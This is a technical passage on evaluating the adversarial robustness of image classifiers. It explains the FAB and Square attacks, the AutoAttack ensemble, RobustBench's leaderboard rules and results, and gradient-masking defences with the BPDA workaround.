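FAB is a minimum-distance attack like Carlini-Wagner, but it has no constant c to search for. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes where the class boundary would then lie, and moves there. The earlier DeepFool attack works the same way, but Croce and Hein point out that it is designed only to reach the boundary quickly, and nothing keeps it close to the original image.

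Let zᵢ(x) be the logit of class i and y the correct class. Around the current image xₖ, FAB approximates the boundary between y and a wrong class i by the flat surface of all images x with

zᵢ(xₖ) − z_y(xₖ) + ⟨∇zᵢ(xₖ) − ∇z_y(xₖ), x − xₖ⟩ = 0,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The distance from xₖ to this surface is

|zᵢ(xₖ) − z_y(xₖ)| / ‖∇zᵢ(xₖ) − ∇z_y(xₖ)‖

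FAB divides the logit gap by the L2 norm of the gradient difference in an L2 attack, and by the sum of its absolute values in an L∞ attack. Suppose one wrong class trails by 2 logits and its gradient difference has an absolute sum of 100. Its boundary is about 0.02 away in L∞. If another class trails by 3 logits but has a sum of 300, its boundary is only 0.01 away, so FAB targets that class.

Each iteration has five steps:

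1. Choose the wrong class whose approximate boundary is nearest.
2. Find the point on that boundary closest to the current image, considering only valid pixel values.
3. Find the point on the same boundary closest to the original image.
4. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the boundary.
5. If the network now gets the image wrong, save it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then move a tenth of the way back to the original.

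Step 2 keeps pixel values within the valid limits, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits at first and clips afterwards, which can leave the result short of the boundary. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, (0.9, 0.5), and the approximate boundary is where the two values add up to 1.8. In L2, the nearest point without limits is (1.1, 0.7). Clipping turns this into (1.0, 0.7), which adds up to only 1.7. FAB includes the limits in the calculation and gets (1.0, 0.8), which is on the boundary. The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixel values, which is little compared with a pass through a deep network. If no valid image lies on the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the valid image nearest to it.

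Steps 3 and 4 pull the search towards the original image. Suppose the original is at (0.3, 0.3), the current image is at (0.5, 0.6), and the approximate boundary is where the first value equals 0.6. The nearest boundary point to the current image is (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest one to the original is (0.6, 0.3). The second would be a much smaller change, but FAB computed the approximation at the current image, and it may be badly wrong that far away. FAB therefore gives the second point a weight of

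α = min( d / (d + d₀), α_max )

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current image and the original to the boundary. Here d = 0.1 and d₀ = 0.3, so the ratio is 0.25. With a cap of α_max = 0.1, and leaving out the overshoot, FAB moves to (0.6, 0.57). That is 0.40 from the original, compared with 0.42 for (0.6, 0.6). If the network misclassifies this image, step 5 takes the search back to (0.57, 0.543), and the next iteration approximates the boundary again from there. In this way FAB moves along the boundary towards the part nearest the original.

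Croce and Hein tested these additions on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The weighted average alone made the attack stronger than DeepFool. It also improved the attack when the backward step was used, at the same number of restarts.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the straight line between its best adversarial example and the original. If the wrong class leads by 1 logit at the adversarial example and trails by 3 at the original, a linear network would switch class a quarter of the way back to the original, so FAB tries that point. It does this three times, narrowing the segment each time. The published formula for the point has a plus sign in the divisor where it needs a minus. FAB can also restart from a random point half as far from the original as the best adversarial example found so far.

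FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels in the distance formula. This protects it against some gradient masking. On the neural level sets network, where attacks using the cross-entropy loss had almost no effect, FAB lowered robust accuracy to 40.73%. Croce and Hein also credit FAB with AutoAttack's success on defences such as feature scattering, where PGD had needed unusually large steps. But targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered robust accuracy on the feature scattering network slightly further than FAB did, to 37.29% against 38.48%, so FAB doesn't fully explain that success.

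FAB still depends on gradients, and it can fail completely when they are misleading. For example, it found no adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 defence that uses k-winners-take-all, an activation function that makes the network's output jump as the image changes.

#### Why AutoAttack uses targeted FAB

The original FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration to find the nearest boundary. This is practical with ten classes, but ImageNet requires 1,000 gradients per iteration, each as large as the image. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class. AutoAttack runs it against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

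The targeted version also tends to be stronger. On 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks, nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs, by up to 4.7 points. Some of this difference may come from the extra runs. The untargeted version did better on eight of nine MNIST networks, but Croce and Hein kept the targeted one because Square Attack is stronger than both on MNIST.

### Square Attack: random search with patches

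At each step, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes a random change to the image and checks the network's scores. It keeps the change if the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class shrinks, and otherwise goes back to the previous image. It stops once a wrong class has the highest score.

The L∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly moving each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full ε. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square. The attack then clips the result to the allowed range. With ε = 8, a value that was originally 100 is always at 92 or 108. Adding 16 to 92 gives 108, while adding 16 to 108 gives 124, which is clipped back to 108. A proposal therefore moves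 all of a colour channel's values in the square to the same end of their allowed ranges. Nearly every value stays at the full perturbation size, which suits L∞ because changing more pixels by ε doesn't increase the L∞ distance.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. The first squares cover a fraction p of the image, and the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this schedule for 10,000 queries and recommend rescaling it for other budgets. AutoAttack uses 5,000 queries but keeps the original schedule, with p starting at 0.8. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, that gives squares of these sizes:

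| Queries made so far | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Side of the square, in pixels | 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The attack stops before it gets to squares of 3 and 2 pixels, which it would have tried with the schedule rescaled.

Squares work well against convolutional networks because the first layer applies small filters, often 3×3 pixels, at every position. A change can affect a filter's output most when it fills the filter's whole window. A 4×4 square contains four complete 3×3 windows, whereas a 2×8 rectangle with the same number of pixels contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to it contains the most windows.

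They also measured the benefit on an undefended ImageNet network. The attack needed an average of 401 queries to fool the network when it changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. It needed 153 when it changed the same number of pixels in a square, and 73 when each colour channel also had one sign throughout the square. Starting from a random pattern instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91. On another undefended network, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

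In the L2 version, all the changes share one budget, so the attack can't change each value independently. It picks two square windows, removes the existing change from one, and uses the freed budget in the other. The new pattern has a positive peak beside a negative one, which gives strong local contrast.

### Why random search survives gradient masking

Gradient masking can also defeat black-box attacks, because many of them estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and comparing the outputs. Square Attack compares images that differ by 2ε across a whole patch, so it doesn't rely on the slope at any one point.

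Goodfellow's staircase, for example, has no effect on Square Attack at ε = 8/255, because the pixel values of every image the attack proposes are already multiples of 1/255. But the attack needs scores that vary. If a network outputs only probabilities, and they round to exactly 1 and 0 for every proposal, no proposal scores better than another.

An adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues shows the effect on a real model. They trained it against L∞ changes, and its gradients are known to mislead PGD when the attacker is limited in L2 instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

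| L2 perturbation size | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Restarting PGD many times can also get around gradient masking, but it takes a lot of computation. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, robust accuracy was 70.6% under one run of PGD, 5.0% under 10,000 runs, and 2.6% under a single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries. On the CIFAR-10 version of the defence, it was 27.0% under one run of PGD, 1.7% under 100 runs, and 7.2% under Square Attack.

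Square Attack ignores gradients, which puts it at a disadvantage when the gradients are good. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, it leaves robust accuracy at 53.10%, almost nine points higher than targeted Auto-PGD does. It helps AutoAttack mainly on unusual networks and on MNIST, where it was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine networks Croce and Hein tested, tying with targeted Auto-PGD on one.

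### The standard recipe

Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the public repository for their code, list the four attacks of the standard version in this order:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
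| Square Attack, untargeted | 1 | up to 5,000 queries |

These settings date from August 2020. The first release, earlier that year, used the untargeted versions of DLR and FAB, so AutoAttack figures from before August aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

AutoAttack first sets aside the test images that the network already misclassifies. It runs the first attack on the rest, the second attack on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the first, and so on. The estimate of robust accuracy is the share of all test images that are still classified correctly after the last attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification instead of searching within a limit, so it counts as successful only if the size of that change is no more than ε.

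Running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones saves a lot of computation. An image that the first attack breaks takes at most about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. One that survives all four takes roughly 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes, so robust networks take longer to evaluate than fragile ones. Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks affects only the running time, because an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

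In this invented example with ten images, the network misclassifies image 1 before any attack. A cross marks each image that an attack would break if it ran on all ten.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy under this attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | wrong | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | wrong | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
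| FAB, targeted | wrong | × | × | | × | | × | | | | 50% |
| Square Attack | wrong | × | | | | | | × | | | 70% |

Clean accuracy is 90%. The first attack breaks images 2, 3 and 4, which leaves 60%. The second runs on images 5 to 10 and breaks 5 and 6, which leaves 40%. FAB then breaks image 7. Square Attack, the weakest of the four on its own, breaks image 8, which the other three all missed. Only images 9 and 10 are still classified correctly, so the combined estimate is 20%, half the lowest figure for any single attack.

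Averaging the four accuracies would give 55%, which isn't useful because a real attacker can use whichever method works on each image. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for reporting such averages.

The combination helps more on some networks than on others. The table shows robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on four CIFAR-10 networks. Those in the first column are slightly higher than the ones they obtained with five restarts of Auto-PGD, because AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD only once.

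| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

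On the first network, combining the attacks lowers robust accuracy by only 0.24 points compared with the best single attack. On the others, an evaluator who picked the wrong attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by tens of points. Across 49 networks, targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable, with a result never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Melis, Scionis and colleagues have since isolated each component's contribution in *Less Is More?*.

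### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free in the same sense as Auto-PGD, meaning that it has settings but they are fixed. The fixed settings include FAB's backward step, Square Attack's starting fraction p and its schedule, and the numbers of iterations and restarts, which Auto-PGD on its own leaves open. The evaluator still chooses the norm and ε, and must supply a model that accepts pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns logits.

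Fixed settings make results from different papers easier to compare, but no single setting is best for every network. Andriushchenko and colleagues started Square Attack with p = 0.05 on undefended ImageNet networks, 0.3 on the logit-squeezing networks and 0.8 on robust MNIST networks. AutoAttack uses 0.8 for every network. The iteration counts are also a compromise, because they keep the amount of computation close to what researchers proposing defences already used in their own evaluations.

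### The plus, rand and L1 versions

The "plus" version tests deterministic networks and takes more compute than the standard version. It adds two attacks to the standard four, Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and untargeted FAB. Both use five restarts, as does Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Unlike targeted FAB, untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class, so this version is poorly suited to ImageNet.

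The "rand" version is for networks whose output varies between runs on the same image. It runs only Auto-PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with untargeted DLR, averaging 20 gradients at each step. FAB is unsuitable because it returns images very close to the boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer. In their paper, Croce and Hein also ran a modified Square Attack on some randomised defences, accepting a proposal only if it helped on average over 20 passes, but the repository's "rand" version leaves it out. This probably makes little difference, since Square Attack was far weaker than Auto-PGD on such networks. On one of them, it left robust accuracy at 78.61%, against 48.81% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

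A more serious difference is in how the code checks whether an attack has succeeded. In the paper, Croce and Hein evaluated each randomised network five times and kept, for each image, the adversarial example that worked most often. The code evaluates the network only once. Suppose the first attack produces an image that the network misclassifies 60% of the time, and the second could produce one that it misclassifies 90% of the time. If the network misclassifies the first image in that single evaluation, the code keeps it and never runs the second attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, propose evaluating each candidate 20 times and keeping the one on which the network's accuracy is lowest. They report that this raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points on diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean the input before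 classifying it.

Croce and Hein added an L1 version in March 2021, extending Auto-PGD and Square Attack to that norm. FAB already supported it. In the standard L1 version, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs five times instead of once, and targeted Auto-PGD uses five target classes instead of nine, while FAB still uses nine. AutoAttack also has a "custom" version, in which the user picks the attacks and can change their settings. Its results are AutoAttack scores only in a loose sense, and a paper that reports them needs to list the attacks and settings used.

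### Automatic warnings

Since September 2021, the code has checked for situations in which the standard version may be unsuitable or too weak. It looks for six:

| What triggers the warning | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output changes between runs on the same images | The standard attacks assume a deterministic network |
| The outputs look like probabilities instead of logits | Rounding can hide the differences the attacks rely on |
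| The gradients are zero | Auto-PGD and FAB have no direction to follow |
| The network runs an optimisation of its own while classifying | Gradients through it are hard or very expensive to compute |
| There are too few classes | Targeted DLR needs at least four, and nine targets need ten |
| Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three | The gradient attacks have missed adversarial examples |

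The warnings do not change the score, so a reader of a paper will not know about them unless its authors mention them.

The last check was on the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack had lowered the network's robust accuracy by more than ten points after the three gradient attacks had finished, which suggested that a longer search would lower it further. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The standard AutoAttack run had correctly shown that robust accuracy was far below the 52.4% reported by the defence's inventors, but it had still overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

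The same warning would probably appear for most of the robust MNIST networks in the 2020 tests, since Square Attack usually beat each of the gradient attacks there by more than half a point. The warning means that the white-box attacks did worse than they should have, and that the evaluator should at least give Square Attack more queries and restarts before trusting the score. It doesn't by itself mean that a defence is broken, because most of those networks had undergone some form of adversarial training.

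## The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences and the RobustBench leaderboard

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and used it to test existing defences, covering more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, mostly from recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They downloaded the original networks or requested them from the authors where they could, and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. Almost every defence was less robust than its paper had reported. The RobustBench leaderboard has since applied the same test to newer defences.

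### Reported and measured robustness

Of the 49 deterministic networks, 43 came from defences against L∞ changes and six from defences against L2 changes. For 48 of the 49, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For most of the others it was between 2 and 7 points.

The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. The original evaluation was unusually intensive. It used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 iterations each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack uses about 1,900.

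The small drops are weak evidence against any particular paper. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, and with 1,000 images a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A retrained network may also differ a little from the original, but neither sampling error nor retraining can explain a drop of 30 points.

The large drops changed which defences looked best. These are the five highest robust accuracies that the papers had reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

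| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 58.6% | 29.35% |

Four of the five scored lower under AutoAttack than the much older network by Mądry and colleagues, which reached 44.04%. Anyone who had picked a defence by its published score would probably have chosen one worse than plain adversarial training.

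The defences that held up best were variants of adversarial training, and the top two on CIFAR-10 had also used extra training images. On MNIST, the most robust network came from a method that trains for certification. Its certificate proves that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example within the limit, and AutoAttack failed on 93.96%, so AutoAttack can have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

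Croce and Hein don't present their test as a complete survey. Several authors didn't reply, or couldn't supply a network or code. If authors with doubtful results were less likely to reply, published results as a whole were less reliable than these figures suggest.

### What each attack missed

Testing with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks would have missed many of the overestimates. The table shows how often each attack, on its own, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. It also shows the largest gap between each attack's result and that of the best single attack on the same network.

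| Attack | Networks with a lower figure than reported | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89.5 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | 11.9 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70.9 points |

Square Attack looks weak here, but it beat the reported figure on all nine MNIST networks. The worst shortfalls of FAB and targeted Auto-PGD both come from the k-winners-take-all network, on which Square Attack did best. The other two come from these CIFAR-10 networks:

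| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 93.79% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 31.4% | 15.5% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 2.06% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 0.53% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 58.13% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 71.43% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.26% |

Network A comes from a paper that proposes a replacement for the usual cross-entropy training loss. It had no robustness, but an evaluator who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have thought it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the test. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left only 0.49% robust accuracy, so the error came from the attack's loss.

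Auto-PGD with cross-entropy worked well on network B, which was trained with a penalty on its gradients. Square Attack would have been misleading here, and FAB wasn't much better.

The ensemble adds much less on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Of the 10,000 images tested on the network that scored 59.53%, the other three attacks together broke only one that targeted Auto-PGD had missed.

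A more recent case in which the four attacks disagreed widely comes from face recognition. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on networks with privacy defences, which are meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing the faces in the training data. One such defence, MID, limits how much information about the input a network's internal features carry. At an L∞ size of 0.031, or about 8/255, a MID network had these accuracies on 1,024 images:

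| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (full test set) | 95.0% |
| Square Attack | 88.8% |
| FAB, targeted | 16.9% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.9% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.9% |
| All four | 0% |

Each version of Auto-PGD failed on about nine images, but at least one of the four attacks succeeded on every image. Another privacy defence, NegLS, scored 78.2% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted version. These results show that a network can cause a standard attack to fail by accident. They don't refute any claim, because nobody had claimed that these networks resist adversarial examples.

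When Torp and colleagues also repeated the attacks at smaller perturbation sizes, targeted Auto-PGD did badly on a smaller MID network. At a perturbation size of 0.0025, it left accuracy at 44.0%, while the cross-entropy version reduced it to 12.7%. This 31-point gap is more than twice the targeted attack's worst shortfall in 2020, so its good results on those 49 networks may not hold for other kinds of network.

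### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, covering six models from three papers, with three of the models tested at two perturbation sizes. In all nine tests, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven tests and more than 25 in three.

The most informative results are for JEM, a classifier that also learns to generate images. Its three versions put each image through 0, 1 or 10 random refinement steps before classifying it. At 8/255, the results were:

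| Version | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Most of the apparent benefit of the refinement steps must have come from their interference with the original attack. The reported figures suggest that the steps more than double robustness. But when Croce and Hein made adversarial examples on JEM-0 and reused them on the other two versions, ten refinement steps still rescued fewer than 4% of the images.

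### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and Hein's tables covered only the defences available in 2020. They and six colleagues set up RobustBench to keep such a comparison up to date. Two earlier competitions at the NeurIPS conference had left out anything that came after their deadlines. An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied on outsiders to test them, but too few did.

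RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each dataset and threat model. Each leaderboard fixes ε, which stops authors from choosing the value that makes their defence look best. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use the values given earlier, and CIFAR-100 uses 8/255 in L∞. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard instead use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255 and makes the task very slightly easier.

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

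1. **The gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.** This excludes defences that round the pixel values, as in Goodfellow's staircase example. Black-box attacks can still be used on them, but are usually weaker than gradient attacks. An attacker can often replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but this is hard to standardise because the right approximation depends on the defence.
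2. **The output is deterministic.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging many of them doesn't always solve the problem. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the network may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
3. **The network doesn't run an optimisation of its own while classifying.** Besides the cost of computing gradients through such a process, evaluators usually need a loss designed by hand.

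All three rules exist because AutoAttack might score these defences too highly. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a certificate, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, though they acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and is the basis of some certificates. They chose reliable scores over admitting every kind of defence, and they accept that this may bias the leaderboard. They promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types. Until then, the top entry is the best defence among those that AutoAttack can test, which may not be the best overall.

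To submit a network to RobustBench, authors must have a public paper about it and share the trained weights, though they can ask for the weights to stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying the reported result. They may temporarily list a network without having its weights, but they mark the entry as unverified and can remove it later.

### The best known attack

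The leaderboard lists each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that the maintainers have accepted from any attack. It ranks networks by the best known figure. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, partly because they worry that people will design defences to do well against AutoAttack.

MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one, is an example of an entry with two different figures. AutoAttack puts its robust accuracy at 70.08%, while the attack that Bai and colleagues (2024) adapted to their own defence in *MixedNUTS* puts it at 69.71%, a difference of 37 images out of 10,000. They suspected that the way they mix the outputs would interfere with gradients, so they built a second mixed classifier that is easier to differentiate and let the attacks use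 its gradients against the real one. They left Square Attack unchanged, and it broke no image that the modified gradient attacks had missed, which is a good sign that the gradients were usable.

For 82 of the 98 defended networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, the two figures are the same. Eleven more differ by between 0.01 and 0.13 points, because their developers had added another attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. The table doesn't show whether the figures are so close because AutoAttack is nearly always accurate on the networks that the rules allow, or because nobody has tried very hard to beat it on most of them.

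The remaining differences affect the top of the ranking. MeanSparse is a module that developers can add to a finished network, and the leaderboard includes two networks with it:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| First-placed network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Best network of 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

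MeanSparse raises the robust accuracy of both networks under AutoAttack but slightly lowers it under the best known attacks, which use approximate gradients for the new module. The leaderboard shows no reliability warning for either MeanSparse network, although it does show one for a network with a neural ODE block, whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a stronger attack.

Readers can easily mistake the AutoAttack column for the one that determines a network's rank. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 networks on the four L∞ and L2 leaderboards and named MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. That is the highest AutoAttack score, but RobustBench ranks the network second.

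### From 59.53% to 73.71%

The highest score in the 2020 test for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 59.53%. Later entries have raised it by about 14 points. The table lists the networks that set new records, with the original network by Mądry and colleagues for comparison. All are wide residual networks, and the numbers in the architecture names are depth and width.

| Year | Architecture | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
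|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No network set a record in 2022. Carlini pasted an older copy of the leaderboard, with the 71.07% network still in first place, into a test question that asked a language model to pick out the best defence of each year.

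In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) built the network that currently leads the leaderboard and studied how far such scores can rise. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists their network first. No entry on this leaderboard is newer than 2024, so the record has stood for about two years. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks.

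Larger networks account for only part of the gain. The network that scored 59.53% has the 28-10 architecture, and the best network of that size, trained with 20 million synthetic images, now scores 67.73%. More than half of the 14-point gain therefore didn't require a bigger network. A 2023 paper on training with synthetic images reports 67.31% for a 28-10 network and 70.69% for a 70-16 network, but the larger one was also trained with more than twice as many synthetic images, so the effect of size alone isn't clear.

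Small gaps between neighbouring entries are weak evidence that one network is more robust than the other. If two equally robust networks differ in their results on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points, and the top two networks of 2023 are 0.38 points apart.

Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy. The leading model's 93.68% is close to the 94.78% of the undefended network that RobustBench lists for comparison. But the best ordinary classifier does much better than that network, with a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Bunzel puts at 99.50%, nearly six points above the leading model.

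### Why AutoAttack became the default

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. Carlini and colleagues had published detailed advice on testing defences in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could overestimate robustness. They attributed this to the lack of a reliable procedure that works without tuning for each defence.

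Such a procedure also makes the result depend less on who runs it. The inventors of a defence are usually the ones who test it. Few would weaken an attack on purpose, but once they have a good result, they have little reason to keep looking for a better step size. AutoAttack doesn't require users to choose a step size, so two groups that test the same network at the same ε should get nearly the same score. They can then compare their defences without rerunning each other's experiments.

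AutoAttack is also easy to use. The RobustBench library runs the whole evaluation with a single function call, which suits researchers whose main interest isn't attacks. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how sharply a network's activation function should bend. In one experiment they adversarially trained 150 networks, using three families of activation functions at 50 settings each. They found the highest robust accuracy when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Tuning an attack by hand for each network would have been impractical. They took all their robust accuracies from AutoAttack, which they call the "community-standard ensemble attack", and explained that this let them concentrate on network design.

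Other papers from 2026 use AutoAttack for different purposes. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tests networks trained on distilled datasets, which replace a full training set with a few synthetic images per class. With 50 images per class, one baseline method had a clean accuracy of 69.81% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.00% under AutoAttack at 1/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both AutoAttack accuracy, which is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy, which is a lower bound. The two can be very close. One certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

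Many authors still run older attacks as well. Gonçalves and colleagues combined the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and "C&W" with 30 steps into an ensemble, and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. They also added AutoAttack, which they describe as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". The choice of attack can make a large difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a fast form of adversarial training reached 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

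Scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same test, and some papers use a shortened one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks on the networks it tests, and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The difference matters little within the paper, where every network is tested the same way, but it is larger than the gap between the top two networks of 2023.

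## Defences that AutoAttack misjudges

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients that point towards an error. The standard version assumes that the network always gives the same answer for the same image, and that any answer other than the correct label is a mistake. The evaluator also needs enough compute for thousands of passes through the network per image. If a defence breaks one of these assumptions, on purpose or by accident, AutoAttack can overestimate its robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

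### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018, two years before AutoAttack, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers just accepted at the ICLR conference. All were meant to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a certificate of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the original paper's threat model. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up.

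Athalye and colleagues found three causes of unreliable gradients in defences. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others are random, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. The rest put the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way back.

Their remedy for steps without a derivative is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which gives the output, and a backward pass, which works out how the output depends on each pixel. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and puts a smooth stand-in for the awkward step into the backward pass. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function g before classifying it with f. Cleaning should leave an image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the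 derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

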